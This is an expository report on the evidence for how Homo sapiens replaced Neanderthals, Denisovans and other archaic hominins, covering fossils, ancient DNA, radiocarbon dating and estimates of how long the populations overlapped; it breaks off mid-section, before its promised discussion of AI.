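# How Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals and other archaic hominins, and what the case implies for AI

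## Neanderthals, other archaic hominins and the evidence about them

*Homo sapiens*, the species of all living people, began its main spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. By about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years, had disappeared. The Denisovans of Asia and several other kinds of human also disappeared, at less certain dates. Researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. *Homo sapiens* arrived during a period of unstable climate, when the Neanderthals were already few and scattered, and each of these circumstances could have left much the same sparse record of bones, tools and DNA. People who write about artificial intelligence cite the case as a precedent for what might happen to humans if they shared the world with more capable machines.

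Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, counted more than a dozen serious hypotheses about the disappearance of the Neanderthals alone. They asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 6, how much each of a list of factors had contributed to it, and 216 people, most of them specialists in the period, rated at least one. Small population size averaged highest, at 4.44, and no other factor averaged above 4. Environmental factors as a group averaged 3.08 and the competitive advantages of *Homo sapiens* 2.40, though respondents disagreed widely about both. These ratings are opinions, and fewer than a third of the researchers invited by email replied. Respondents could rate several causes highly, and those who gave high ratings to demographic factors tended to do the same for environmental ones.

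Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Archaic hominins are those other than *Homo sapiens* who were still alive in the last 300,000 years. Modern humans are *Homo sapiens* of any date or culture, including the earliest, whose skulls did not look like those of living people.

### The populations

The oldest fossils that most researchers now assign to modern humans come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues described them in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* (2017). They are dated to 315,000 years ago, plus or minus 34,000, by thermoluminescence, which measures the time since a fire last heated a piece of flint. The faces, jaws and teeth resemble those of later people, but the braincases lack the rounded shape of a living person's. Other early fossils come from Florisbad in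 South Africa and Omo Kibish in Ethiopia. In *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene*, Harvati and Reyes-Centeno (2022) think it possible that several separate African populations, which kept interbreeding, all contributed to the ancestry of living people. Modern humans were taller and more lightly built than Neanderthals, with a chin and a small brow ridge. The brain of a living adult averages roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres. Early modern humans lived by hunting and gathering, like every other hominin of the period.

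Neanderthals lived in western Eurasia from at least 430,000 until about 40,000 years ago, according to Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*. Their known range ran from Iberia to the Altai Mountains of southern Siberia. They were short and heavy, with men averaging about 165 centimetres and 75 kilograms. Their brains averaged about 1,640 cubic centimetres in men and 1,460 in women, larger than the average in any living population. They hunted big game and also ate plants and mushrooms, mostly taking whatever was abundant near home. Customs could differ sharply between neighbours. At Spy in Belgium, the position of the bones suggests deliberate burial, though some researchers doubt it. At Goyet, in the same river basin, the bones are fragmented and show signs of cannibalism, although the people at the two caves were genetically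 very similar.

Geneticists identified the Denisovans before anyone knew what they looked like. DNA from a finger bone found in Denisova Cave in the Altai matched neither modern humans nor Neanderthals, and further work showed that Denisovans were more closely related to Neanderthals than to modern humans. A jaw about 160,000 years old from the Tibetan Plateau contains Denisovan proteins, and Denisovan DNA in some living people in the Philippines, Melanesia and Australia suggests that Denisovans also lived far to the south. This range implies that they coped with cold steppe, thin mountain air and tropical forest. For years the confirmed fossils were little more than teeth and fragments. *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping* (2025) notes that molecular tests have now confirmed the Harbin skull, from northeastern China, as Denisovan. The skull held a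 brain about as large as a living person's. No confirmed skeleton is complete enough to give a body size.

Two small species, perhaps descended from Asian *Homo erectus*, lived on islands in Southeast Asia. *Homo erectus* was a much older species that survived in Asia into the Late Pleistocene. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, was little more than a metre tall, made stone tools and had a brain about a third the size of a living person's. *Homo luzonensis*, from Luzon in the Philippines, is known from teeth and a few small bones, which are not enough to measure its brain size. Harvati and Reyes-Centeno attribute the small size of such hominins to island dwarfing, the process by which large animals confined to islands evolve smaller bodies. Another small-brained species, *Homo naledi*, lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago.

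Whether all of these were separate species depends on the definition. Under the most widely cited one, the biological species concept, populations that interbreed belong to the same species. By that test Neanderthals, Denisovans and modern humans were one species, since each pair produced children. Harvati and Reyes-Centeno argue that the test is too strict for mammals in general. More than a tenth of primate species interbreed with other species, and a survey of 146 mammal crosses found that fertility declines only after about two million years of separation. Modern humans and Neanderthals had been separate for some 500,000 to 700,000 years. Harvati and Reyes-Centeno prefer the term allotaxa, meaning populations that keep distinct bodies over long periods although they can still interbreed. The classification matters for explaining the disappearance, because a population that can interbreed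 with its successors can disappear by merging with them.

### Fossils and stone tools

Fossils are the most direct evidence and the scarcest. In Belgium, excavators recovered 80 pieces of Neanderthal bone from Spy and 101 from Goyet, but judging by their anatomy, these came from at least three people at Spy and at least six at Goyet. DNA has since shown that anatomists had fitted one of the Goyet fragments to the wrong shinbone. Most of the Belgian sites were dug in the nineteenth century, so researchers often cannot tell which bones lay beside which tools. Dating is also uncertain, because radiocarbon dating works only back to about 50,000 years ago and a trace of modern carbon makes an old bone appear younger.

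The distribution of finds also reflects where people have looked. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), which maps Neanderthal sites over the past 130,000 years, lists the history of research, the preservation of remains and local geology among the likely sources of distortion. Africa is the extreme case, with a thin fossil record for the period and most of the continent still unexplored.

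Stone tools are far more plentiful than hominin bones, and archaeologists group them into traditions by how their makers struck and shaped them. Three traditions matter for the end of the Neanderthals. The Mousterian, which Neanderthals made in Europe, relies on flakes struck from a stone core, which the maker often shaped beforehand to control the form of the flake. Modern humans made the Aurignacian, which has long, narrow blades and points of bone and antler. The Châtelperronian, from France and northern Spain, falls between the two in time and combines older techniques with blades. Researchers still dispute who made it. At Arcy-sur-Cure in France, a site central to that dispute, one layer yielded both Neanderthal remains and a bone that researchers attribute to a modern human.

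Tools can mislead researchers about who made them, as they did at Jebel Irhoud. According to Science News' *Oldest known Homo sapiens fossils come from northern Africa, studies claim*, excavators in the 1960s found six human fossils there with tools resembling those at European Neanderthal sites. Researchers first classed the fossils as Neanderthals about 40,000 years old, but they are now the earliest fossils accepted as modern humans, and more than seven times that age. Across Europe, the change from Mousterian to Aurignacian tools remains the best available marker of replacement because so few sites have human bones, but a map drawn from tools alone assumes who made them. The 2026 mapping work therefore searched separately for sites older than the arrival of modern humans, sites with Neanderthal bones, and tool traditions that researchers customarily link to Neanderthals.

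### What ancient DNA can show

DNA can identify the owner of a bone too small for an anatomist to recognise, but after death it breaks into short pieces and mixes with DNA from bacteria and from people who handle the bone. In the samples that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues prepared from late Neanderthals in Belgium and France, typically less than one per cent of the sequences came from any kind of human, and up to 90 per cent of those came from present-day people. The team therefore kept only fragments with chemical damage typical of old DNA. One bone from Goyet was much better preserved, with 37 per cent human DNA, and yielded the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome. Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* (2026) describes a study of 59 Neanderthal sequences of mitochondrial DNA, a short piece inherited only from the mother; 49 of them had already been published. DNA survives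 best in the cold, so the evidence comes overwhelmingly from high latitudes, and African fossils of this age have yielded none.

A single good genome holds information about a whole population. A person has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. At any given place, the two copies descend from one copy in an ancestor who may have lived thousands of generations earlier. Mutations have accumulated at a roughly steady rate since then, so the more the copies differ, the further back that ancestor lived. In a small population, the shared ancestor is usually more recent and the copies differ less. Because different stretches of the chromosomes go back to different ancestors, geneticists can get many dates from one person and use them to estimate how the size of the population changed over time.

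They estimate the effective population size, the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. It is usually well below the head count, for example because only some people leave descendants. The two copies of the Goyet genome differ at about 15 positions in every 100,000, substantially fewer than in living people, and its reconstructed population history closely matches that of a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia.

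If a person's parents were close relatives, long stretches of the person's two genome copies are identical, because both came from the same recent ancestor. Recombination (the reshuffling of chromosomes when eggs and sperm form) shortens these stretches with each generation, so long ones indicate that relatives had children together in the last few generations. Neanderthals from the Altai have many long stretches. The Goyet woman has no excess of them, so her population may have been small over the long run without close relatives having children together.

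The same kind of clock can date interbreeding between populations. The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human inherits whole chromosomes from each parent, and recombination breaks the foreign DNA into smaller pieces over later generations, so longer pieces point to more recent mixture. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues searched ten late Neanderthals for pieces of modern human DNA. They would have expected several pieces longer than one centimorgan if the two populations had mixed after meeting in Europe. A centimorgan is a genetic distance over which recombination makes a cut about once in a hundred generations. The longest piece they found was 0.41 centimorgans, which fits a much older contact or DNA that both lineages had kept from a common ancestor.

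Dates based only on mitochondrial DNA deserve more caution. A Neanderthal tooth from Couvin in Belgium came from a layer radiocarbon-dated to between about 50,000 and 44,000 years ago, but its mitochondrial DNA suggests an age above 100,000 years when the calculation leaves out the radiocarbon dates. Mitochondrial DNA also traces only one line of ancestors. For example, the 430,000-year-old people of Sima de los Huesos in Spain resemble Denisovans in their mitochondrial DNA but Neanderthals in the rest of their genome.

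### Four outcomes

"Replacement" means that one population took the place of another in a region, whatever the cause. Four processes can produce it, and accounts of the Neanderthals often conflate them.

A population can go extinct before any rival reaches it, or for reasons unrelated to the rival. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) that mating between relatives, a fall in births when partners are hard to find, and runs of bad luck in births and deaths might have been enough to wipe out the small Neanderthal population. Their models show that this could have happened. Showing that it did would require finding regions where the last Neanderthals clearly predate the first modern humans, and the dates are seldom precise enough for that.

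Displacement by competition requires some kind of contact but not violence. Newcomers hunt the same herds and occupy the same valleys, and the residents raise fewer children or fail to return to land they have left. Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two populations that depend on exactly the same limiting resources cannot coexist indefinitely. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) notes that coexistence is possible where resources and ways of life allow it. The surviving population need not be superior. In the models of Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman, neither population has an advantage, and the Neanderthals disappear because more people migrate from Africa into Europe than the other way.

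Killing is the deliberate use of violence by one population against the other. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* (2026) separates it from indirect ways modern humans may have caused the disappearance, such as disease and competition for resources. The main evidence for killing would be wounds and cut marks on bone, but even clear ones, like those on the Goyet bones, do not show who made them. Disease fits none of the four neatly, because modern humans could have passed on an infection through contact, without rivalry or intent. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt grouped it with environmental causes, and about 30 per cent of their respondents answered "don't know" when asked about epidemics.

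In absorption, a population disappears because its members or their children join another one, and some of its DNA survives. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculated in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* that small, repeated arrivals of modern humans in Neanderthal groups could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years. The model gives neither side an advantage, but it assumes a practically unlimited supply of modern humans. If the model is right, late Neanderthals should have carried a good deal of recent modern human DNA, but the ten from Belgium and France carried none that researchers could detect. This is evidence against this form of absorption in northwestern Europe, but not against Neanderthals joining modern human bands. Their DNA would then have ended up in modern human genomes, and Neanderthal DNA still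 makes up about two to three per cent of the ancestry of people outside Africa.

The four can act together, in proportions that vary by region. Marco Vidal-Cordasco of the University of Cantabria and colleagues simulated Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago under thousands of combinations of climate and population. Discover's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction* (2026) reports that climate alone often emptied particular regions of Neanderthals but wiped them out everywhere in fewer than two per cent of runs. Extinction became much more likely when modern humans spread in large numbers and kept the survivors from resettling the land they had lost. Even without modern humans, the simulated Neanderthals declined from east to west and from north to south, partly along the routes by which modern humans entered Europe, so we cannot tell from the direction of a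 retreat alone whether climate or modern humans drove it.

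## When Neanderthals disappeared and how long they overlapped with modern humans

The plausibility of each of the four outcomes in a region depends partly on whether modern humans were already there. For example, a quick conquest is unlikely if both populations lived there for two thousand years. The dates that could show whether they overlapped are close to the oldest age that radiocarbon can measure, and many earlier measurements were thousands of years too young.

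### Why old bone appears younger than it is

Plants take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that forms in the upper atmosphere, and animals get it from their food. After death, they stop replacing the carbon-14 that decays. Laboratories conventionally calculate radiocarbon ages with a half-life of 5,568 years, so a bone dated to 50,000 radiocarbon years has been through about nine half-lives and retains about 0.2 per cent of its carbon-14.

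A 50,000-year-old bone retains about 0.2 per cent of the carbon-14 it had in life. If 1 per cent of the carbon in a laboratory's sample is modern, from soil, glue or someone's hands, the total rises to about 1.2 per cent and the bone appears to be 35,600 years old. Even 0.1 per cent of modern carbon would make it appear to be about 46,700 years old. In a 5,000-year-old bone, 1 per cent of modern carbon would reduce the apparent age by only about 70 years.

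The errors that contamination causes in radiocarbon dating almost all make Neanderthal bones appear too young. Contaminants from petroleum, such as paraffin, have lost all their carbon-14 and make a bone appear older, but 1 per cent of such carbon adds only about 80 years. Dates from badly cleaned bones will therefore make Neanderthals seem to have survived later, and overlapped with modern humans for longer, than they did.

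Radiocarbon years also differ from calendar years, because the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied. Laboratories convert one into the other with a calibration curve, built from tree rings and other records of independently known age. In this report, "radiocarbon years" refers to the raw result and "years ago" to calendar years after conversion. Djakovic, Key and Soressi explain in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (2022) that the production of carbon-14 rose steeply as the Earth's magnetic field moved into a disturbance called the Laschamp excursion. An animal that died late in this period started with more carbon-14 than one that died early, so it appears too young by comparison. As a result, radiocarbon dates for the period between about 48,000 and 40,000 years ago are spread over almost twice as many years as actually passed. Earlier curves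 did not allow for this, but IntCal20, which came into use in 2020, does. With the new curve, many dates bunch together around 43,000 to 42,000 years ago, and the change from Neanderthals to modern humans looks shorter and slightly earlier.

### Cleaner samples and better models

Laboratories usually date collagen, the main protein in bone. Ultrafiltration passes the dissolved collagen through a fine filter that holds back the long protein chains and lets smaller molecules through, including much of the contamination. Contaminants that have bonded to the collagen stay with it, so some laboratories isolate a single amino acid, hydroxyproline, which occurs almost only in mammalian collagen. This removes carbon from soil or varnish.

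The burials at Sungir in Russia are a good test of radiocarbon dating because archaeologists believed they were close in age. Earlier results ranged from about 19,000 to 29,000 radiocarbon years. *New Hydroxyproline Radiocarbon Dates from Sungir, Russia* (Nalawade-Chavan, McCullagh and Hedges, 2014) reports dates of about 30,000 radiocarbon years for hydroxyproline from two of the skeletons and from a mammoth bone at the site.

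Devièse, Abrams and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating the timing of Neanderthal disappearance in Northwest Europe*, applied the method to Neanderthals from Belgium. The age of a vertebra from Spy rose from 36,250 to 41,600 radiocarbon years, and that of a tooth rose from 34,650 to 41,500. At Engis, a child's skullcap had given ages between about 27,000 and 30,500 radiocarbon years, but a tooth from the same child now gave 39,900. The new dates are less precise because a single amino acid leaves much less carbon to measure. The margin of error on the vertebra grew from 500 to 2,400 years either way.

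Even hydroxyproline dating failed to give a reliable date for a shoulder blade from Spy. Three earlier attempts had given between 23,880 and 31,810 radiocarbon years, and hydroxyproline gave 33,700, still surprisingly young for a Neanderthal. The team then looked for DNA in the bone and found that about a tenth of the mitochondrial fragments came from cattle or their relatives and the rest from modern people. Hardly any showed the damage typical of old DNA. Someone had probably hardened the bone with glue made from cattle bones, a common practice in the nineteenth century. Such glue is collagen, so chemical treatment cannot separate it from the Neanderthal's own, and the team set the date aside. From the remaining dates, Devièse and colleagues estimated that Neanderthals disappeared from northwestern Europe between 44,200 and 40,600 years ago. The earlier estimate for Spy had been 41,210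 to 37,830 years ago.

Researchers can also narrow a date by using the sample's position in the ground, since deeper layers are normally older. A Bayesian model, which combines measurements with prior knowledge, starts from the possible ages of each sample and gives little weight to combinations that contradict the order of the layers. It also estimates when a phase of occupation began and ended, and identifies samples that do not fit. It cannot correct a bias that all the samples share. If a laboratory leaves the same varnish in every bone, for example, the dates may match the order of the layers and still be wrong.

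In 2026, researchers were still getting dates from the Goyet bones that they considered too young. Rougier, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2016), in *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe*, had dated ten of the bones directly and placed the group between 45,500 and 40,500 years ago. They suspected that contamination explained the youngest results, in which case all the bones might be 44,000 to 45,500 years old. One bone had given a date of only 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, probably because of varnish, according to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*. Its researchers dated two more Goyet specimens to 37,560 to 36,430 and 38,880 to 37,030 years ago, and rejected both results as too young.

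Their reasons were sensible but not conclusive. The varnished bone has the same mitochondrial DNA as another bone from Goyet dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago, but a maternal line can keep an identical sequence for many generations. Molecular estimates put the varnished bone and one of the two new specimens at about 41,000 years old, but the ranges are wide enough to include the rejected dates, and the method is calibrated with radiocarbon dates from other Neanderthals. They also argued that Neanderthals should have been gone by 40,000 years ago, but the dates are supposed to establish when Neanderthals disappeared.

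Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found better evidence for contamination. They showed from DNA that several Goyet fragments belonged to one person, but the radiocarbon ranges for that person's bones do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. They also warn that modern carbon may have affected some of the youngest dates, which run down to about 36,000 years ago, among their 34 late Neanderthals from Belgium and France.

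### Europe as a whole

The University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans 'overlapped' in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014) describes a six-year project in which Thomas Higham and colleagues used the improved methods to date about 200 samples of bone, charcoal and shell from 40 sites between Spain and Russia. They cleaned the bone by ultrafiltration and built models that combined the dates with the order of the layers. The Mousterian ended between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, at 95 per cent probability. The timing varied by region, which suggests that Neanderthals survived longer in scattered areas.

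To measure the overlap, the team dated the arrival of modern humans by the start of the Uluzzian, a tool tradition in Italy that began around 45,000 years ago. Comparing that date with the end of the Mousterian gave an overlap of 2,600 to 5,400 years, again at 95 per cent probability.

The arrival date was the weaker of the two dates being compared. The link between the Uluzzian and modern humans rested on teeth from one Italian cave, Grotta del Cavallo. The teeth's age came from shell beads in the same layer, and *Neandertal Demise* (2014), a review of the archaeological evidence, lists it among the dates some researchers dispute. But other evidence places people with early Aurignacian tools in Italy before the Mousterian had clearly ended elsewhere. Volcanic ash covers their layers at two sites, and argon dating, which does not depend on carbon, puts the ash at about 39,300 years ago.

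Wil Roebroeks, an archaeologist at Leiden University, accepted the dates but objected that the study relied largely on stone tools, which nobody had conclusively tied to one kind of human or another (Jordans, *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix*, 2014). It is least clear who made the tools in the traditions between the Mousterian and the Aurignacian, which come from the centuries when the two populations could have met.

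### Late survivors in southern Iberia

Researchers long thought that the last Neanderthals survived in southern Spain and Portugal and at Gorham's Cave in Gibraltar, well after they had vanished elsewhere. Higham's team could not confirm the late dates and suggested that contamination had made the earlier results too young. This weakens the claim but doesn't disprove it, because collagen decays quickly in warm ground and southern bones often hold too little to clean and date again.

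Newer measurements have cast doubt on some other late dates. In 2014, *Neandertal Demise* cited three as evidence of overlap: a child from Spy at roughly 38,500 to 36,900 years, remains from Vindija in Croatia at about 38,000, and the last Mousterian layer at Cueva Antón in southeastern Spain at 37,400. Devièse and colleagues have since dated a milk tooth from the Spy child to 41,700 radiocarbon years, about 8,000 more than the earlier radiocarbon date. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues dated the Vindija individual with the best genome to about 45,000 years ago.

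Cueva Antón in southern Spain remains a possible case of later survival. A Live Science article updated in February 2026 still described Neanderthals living in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, with painted shells at the site that may be about 36,600 years old. If those dates are right, Neanderthals outlasted Higham's estimate for the end of the Mousterian by about two thousand years, but a single site with tools and shells is weak evidence for that.

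At Gruta da Oliveira in Portugal, one Neanderthal layer appears to be later than the first modern human occupation at another cave in the same limestone hills, but its date may also be too young. If so, according to *The early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia* (2020), no Neanderthal site in Portugal is younger than about 42,000 years, and the two populations may never have been there at the same time.

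### Tools without owners

Roebroeks's objection proved justified at Ranis in central Germany. The site gave its name to part of the Lincombian–Ranisian–Jerzmanowician (LRJ), a tool tradition found across northern Europe and best known for long stone points made on blades. Some archaeologists credited the LRJ to Neanderthals and others to modern humans. The falsely young dates from Spy had seemed to support a Neanderthal origin, because they placed the Spy Neanderthals in the same period as the LRJ and the cave also contained LRJ tools.

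*Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago* (Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports a new excavation of the Ranis cave, which dug beneath a fallen rock 1.7 metres thick that had stopped excavators in the 1930s. The team used proteins to identify human bone among the new fragments and also searched the boxes from the old excavation. They found 13 human pieces and tested 11 for mitochondrial DNA, and all 11 carried the modern human type. A model of 28 radiocarbon dates, with only one outlier, put the two LRJ layers at 47,500 to 45,770 and 46,820 to 43,260 years ago. Direct dates on six bones from the 1930s boxes fell between 46,950 and 42,200 years ago. Mitochondrial DNA could not rule out Neanderthal fathers, but nuclear genomes from six of the remains have since confirmed that these were modern humans.

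This settles who made the LRJ tools at Ranis, and makes it likely that modern humans made them elsewhere. It also reopens the question of whether modern humans and Neanderthals met in Belgium. The last Mousterian and the first Aurignacian there are up to 4,000 years apart, and dates on bone tools also suggest that the two populations never met. But LRJ tools were found at both Spy and Goyet. If modern humans left those too, they may have used the same caves while Neanderthals still lived in the region. The nineteenth-century excavators mixed the layers, so we can't tell when the tools were left there.

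The Châtelperronian dispute has lasted longer and matters more for the length of the overlap. Neanderthal remains have come from Châtelperronian layers at two French sites, Saint-Césaire and the Grotte du Renne at Arcy-sur-Cure. Critics reply that bones or tools could have moved between layers. *The Reality of Neandertal Symbolic Behavior at the Grotte du Renne* (2011) defends the association at Arcy. It reports no sign of mixing on the scale the critics' argument requires, and attributes the odd radiocarbon dates there to poorly cleaned samples. Higham's team suggested that modern humans might have made both the Châtelperronian and the Uluzzian, since the two begin at about the same time.

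In 2022, Djakovic and colleagues considered the simplest explanation to be that Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian tools, mainly because no other kind of human had been found in a Châtelperronian layer. The modern human bone from Arcy weakens that argument, but it does not show that modern humans made the tools, and a bone can move up or down between layers.

The estimated overlap depends considerably on who made the Châtelperronian tools. If Neanderthals made them, they were still in France when the industry ended about 39,800 years ago. If modern humans made them, they had arrived by the time it began, between about 45,300 and 44,200 years ago. Directly dated Neanderthal bones in the region continue until nearly 40,500 years ago, so in that case the overlap would be roughly 3,400 to 4,900 years, well above the 1,400 to 2,900 years that Djakovic and colleagues calculated. If both populations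 made such tools, the Châtelperronian cannot be used to date the presence of either.

### Overlap on a continent and in a valley

Another difficulty is that archaeologists almost never find the first or last member of a population. Djakovic and colleagues tried to address this with optimal linear estimation, a method from conservation science for estimating when a species died out after its last recorded sighting. The method uses the spacing of the latest known dates. If they are close together, the population probably disappeared soon after the last one, whereas wide gaps suggest that it disappeared much later. The same calculation can be run backwards from the earliest known dates to estimate when a population first appeared.

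The study used 66 radiocarbon dates, including ten taken directly from Neanderthal bones in France and Belgium. The Protoaurignacian, the earliest form of the Aurignacian in the region, began between 42,650 and 42,270 years ago. The Neanderthals represented by the dated bones disappeared between 40,870 and 40,460 years ago, and the Châtelperronian ended between 39,890 and 39,800 years ago. The study's method gave results close to those of a Bayesian model of the same data, so large gaps in the record are unlikely to have distorted the results. However, only two milk teeth, both from Italy, link the Protoaurignacian to modern humans. The laboratories that dated the French Neanderthals also used ultrafiltration, not hydroxyproline, so the bones may prove older, which would shorten the overlap.

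For Europe as a whole, newer finds point to a longer overlap. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024) gives at least 5,000 years, and a tooth from Mandrin Cave in France could make the overlap much longer. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* compares tool traditions by region and finds a long overlap in the upper Danube basin but hardly any in northern Europe. The northern result predates the Ranis finds and may need revision. The table converts the spans into generations of 28 years.

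| Area | What researchers compared | Overlap in years | Generations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Uluzzian and Mousterian | 2,600–5,400 | 90–190 | University of Oxford |
| Europe | Early modern humans and last Neanderthals | at least 5,000 | at least 180 | *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* |
| France and northern Spain | Protoaurignacian and Neanderthal bones | 1,400–2,200 | 50–80 | Djakovic and colleagues |
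| France and northern Spain | Protoaurignacian and Châtelperronian | 2,400–2,900 | 85–105 | Djakovic and colleagues |
| Upper Danube | Tool traditions | at least 3,300 | at least 120 | *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* |
| Northern Europe | Tool traditions | hardly any | few, if any | *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* |

None of these figures shows that Neanderthals and modern humans lived close enough to meet. The two could have overlapped in Europe for 5,000 years with modern humans in Germany and Neanderthals in Spain. Higham told Jordans that his team saw no overlap in where the two populations settled. Ten years later he told Live Science that modern humans seem to have reached some areas after Neanderthals had left, but that the two probably overlapped in others.

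Even the regional figures may include periods when the two groups lived in separate areas, with a boundary between them that moved over time. In France and northern Spain, the oldest Protoaurignacian dates cluster in the south, while the Châtelperronian dates that overlap with them come from further north. At every site that contains both traditions, the Protoaurignacian lies above the Châtelperronian. Across much of western Eurasia, empty layers separate the last Neanderthal occupation of a cave from the first modern human one. Radiocarbon dating is also too imprecise to show whether both groups used a single valley at the same time. Its margins of error range from several hundred to more than two thousand years, so groups that were there 500 years apart, or about 18 generations, can appear to have overlapped.

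The firmest evidence of a local meeting therefore comes from DNA. A modern human from Peștera cu Oase in Romania, who lived about 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations earlier, or about 110 to 170 years. Devièse and colleagues caution that his radiocarbon date may be too young, because the laboratory did not isolate one specific amino acid for dating. If so, the meeting happened earlier, but the interval between him and his Neanderthal ancestor stays the same.

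## Earlier arrivals of modern humans that did not last

Some modern humans left Africa and reached the eastern Mediterranean more than 100,000 years before others met Neanderthals in Europe, around 45,000 years ago. Neanderthals lived in the eastern Mediterranean after these early arrivals. Any explanation of why Neanderthals disappeared must therefore also explain why they survived the earlier encounters.

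### Greece and the Levant

The oldest candidate is Apidima 1, part of a skull from Apidima Cave, in a sea cliff in southern Greece. Researchers found it in the late 1970s in a block of cemented rubble, close to a second damaged skull, Apidima 2, and long assumed that both belonged to the same kind of hominin. Harvati, Röding and colleagues (2019), in *Apidima Cave fossils provide earliest evidence of Homo sapiens in Eurasia*, dated the skulls separately by the uranium-series method. Buried bone takes up uranium from its surroundings, and the uranium decays at a known rate, so the method usually gives a minimum age. Apidima 2 took up its uranium about 170,000 years ago. Apidima 1 did so about 210,000 years ago, in a different setting, before the rubble hardened around both skulls.

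Apidima 2 has a nearly complete face and the continuous brow ridge of a Neanderthal. Apidima 1 is only the back of a skull. Harvati and colleagues mirrored its better-preserved side to complete the shape and compared it with 23 modern human skulls, six Neanderthal skulls and nine others from the Middle Pleistocene, which ended about 130,000 years ago. The back is rounded and has no Neanderthal bulge. Their statistical test classed the braincase as modern human with 100 per cent probability, and its midline profile with 93 per cent. These probabilities only show which of the compared groups fits best, so they would be misleading if the skull came from another population.

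A rival study assigned both skulls to a population between European *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, and no stone tools lay with either skull. On one index of braincase shape, the Jebel Irhoud skulls from Morocco fell among the Neanderthals, while Apidima 1, from Greece, fell among modern humans. Apidima 1 therefore looks more modern than the oldest accepted fossils of the species. This is possible because it is about 100,000 years younger, but the case for classifying it as a modern human still rests on half a braincase. *New Middle Pleistocene Hominin Dental Remains From Velika Balanica, Serbia* treats a modern human presence at Apidima as only a possibility and places early Neanderthals in the Balkans around 300,000 years ago. If Apidima 1 was a modern human, its people probably entered a region where Neanderthals had already lived, and Neanderthals were living there 40,000 years later.

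The evidence from the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean coast, is firmer. At Misliya Cave in Israel, excavators found part of an upper jaw with all the teeth on its left side. Stringer and Crété (2022), in *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens*, assign it to modern humans and date it to at least about 174,000 years ago. *On holes and strings*, a study of early ornaments, dates it to between 177,000 and 194,000 years ago.

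Skeletons from two other Israeli caves, Skhul and Qafzeh, are about 130,000 to 100,000 years old, and Stringer and Crété count them as modern humans too. Shell beads from Skhul are among the earliest known, and people at Qafzeh strung shells that already had natural holes.

Neanderthals appear in the Levant after the modern humans of Skhul and Qafzeh. Harvati and colleagues suggest the same sequence for southern Greece, where modern humans gave way to Neanderthals and returned around 40,000 years ago. This sequence does not show that Neanderthals drove modern humans out, because modern humans could have died out or left long before Neanderthals arrived. Stringer and Crété suggest that the two lineages could also have lived in the Levant at the same time, citing a Neanderthal-like jaw and braincase from Nesher Ramla in Israel.

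Some researchers also report modern humans in southern China, Sumatra and northern Australia before 60,000 years ago, but others doubt the evidence.

### Grotte Mandrin

Grotte Mandrin is a rock shelter above the middle Rhône valley in France. One of its layers contained tools of a tradition called the Neronian and a child's tooth, about 54,000 years old, that the excavators identify as modern human. *The three waves*, which accepts the identification, dates the layer to between 56,800 and 51,700 years ago. Neanderthals had used the shelter before, and the five layers above contain Mousterian tools and Neanderthal teeth. No other known site has a modern human layer between Neanderthal ones. *The three waves* estimates that the newcomers arrived within a year of the end of the earlier Neanderthal stay. If that is right, the two populations lived in the area at the same time, which radiocarbon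 dates could not have shown. Modern humans then disappear from the sequence until tools of the Protoaurignacian appear around 42,000 years ago.

Other researchers are more cautious. *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle*, a study of the Ranis people, refers to "preliminary claims" from southeastern France, and Djakovic and colleagues call an arrival 54,000 years ago only possible. The main weakness is that the claim depends so heavily on one child's tooth. If the tooth is a Neanderthal's, nothing else at the site establishes an early visit by modern humans, because Mandrin has not yielded a modern human genome and the Neronian tools alone are not enough to identify their makers. Mixing between layers is a smaller worry, because *Convergent Evidence of Eagle Talons Used by Late Neanderthals in Europe* rates the preservation of the sediments as good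 to excellent.

### Modern human DNA in Neanderthals

Neanderthal genomes provide evidence of early contact that does not depend on identifying fossils. In *Recurrent gene flow between Neanderthals and modern humans*, Li, Comi and colleagues searched the DNA of 2,000 living people for stretches that match a Neanderthal genome. Their program, IBDmix, does not need the reference group that earlier methods used, which was usually made up of living Africans assumed to have little or no Neanderthal ancestry.

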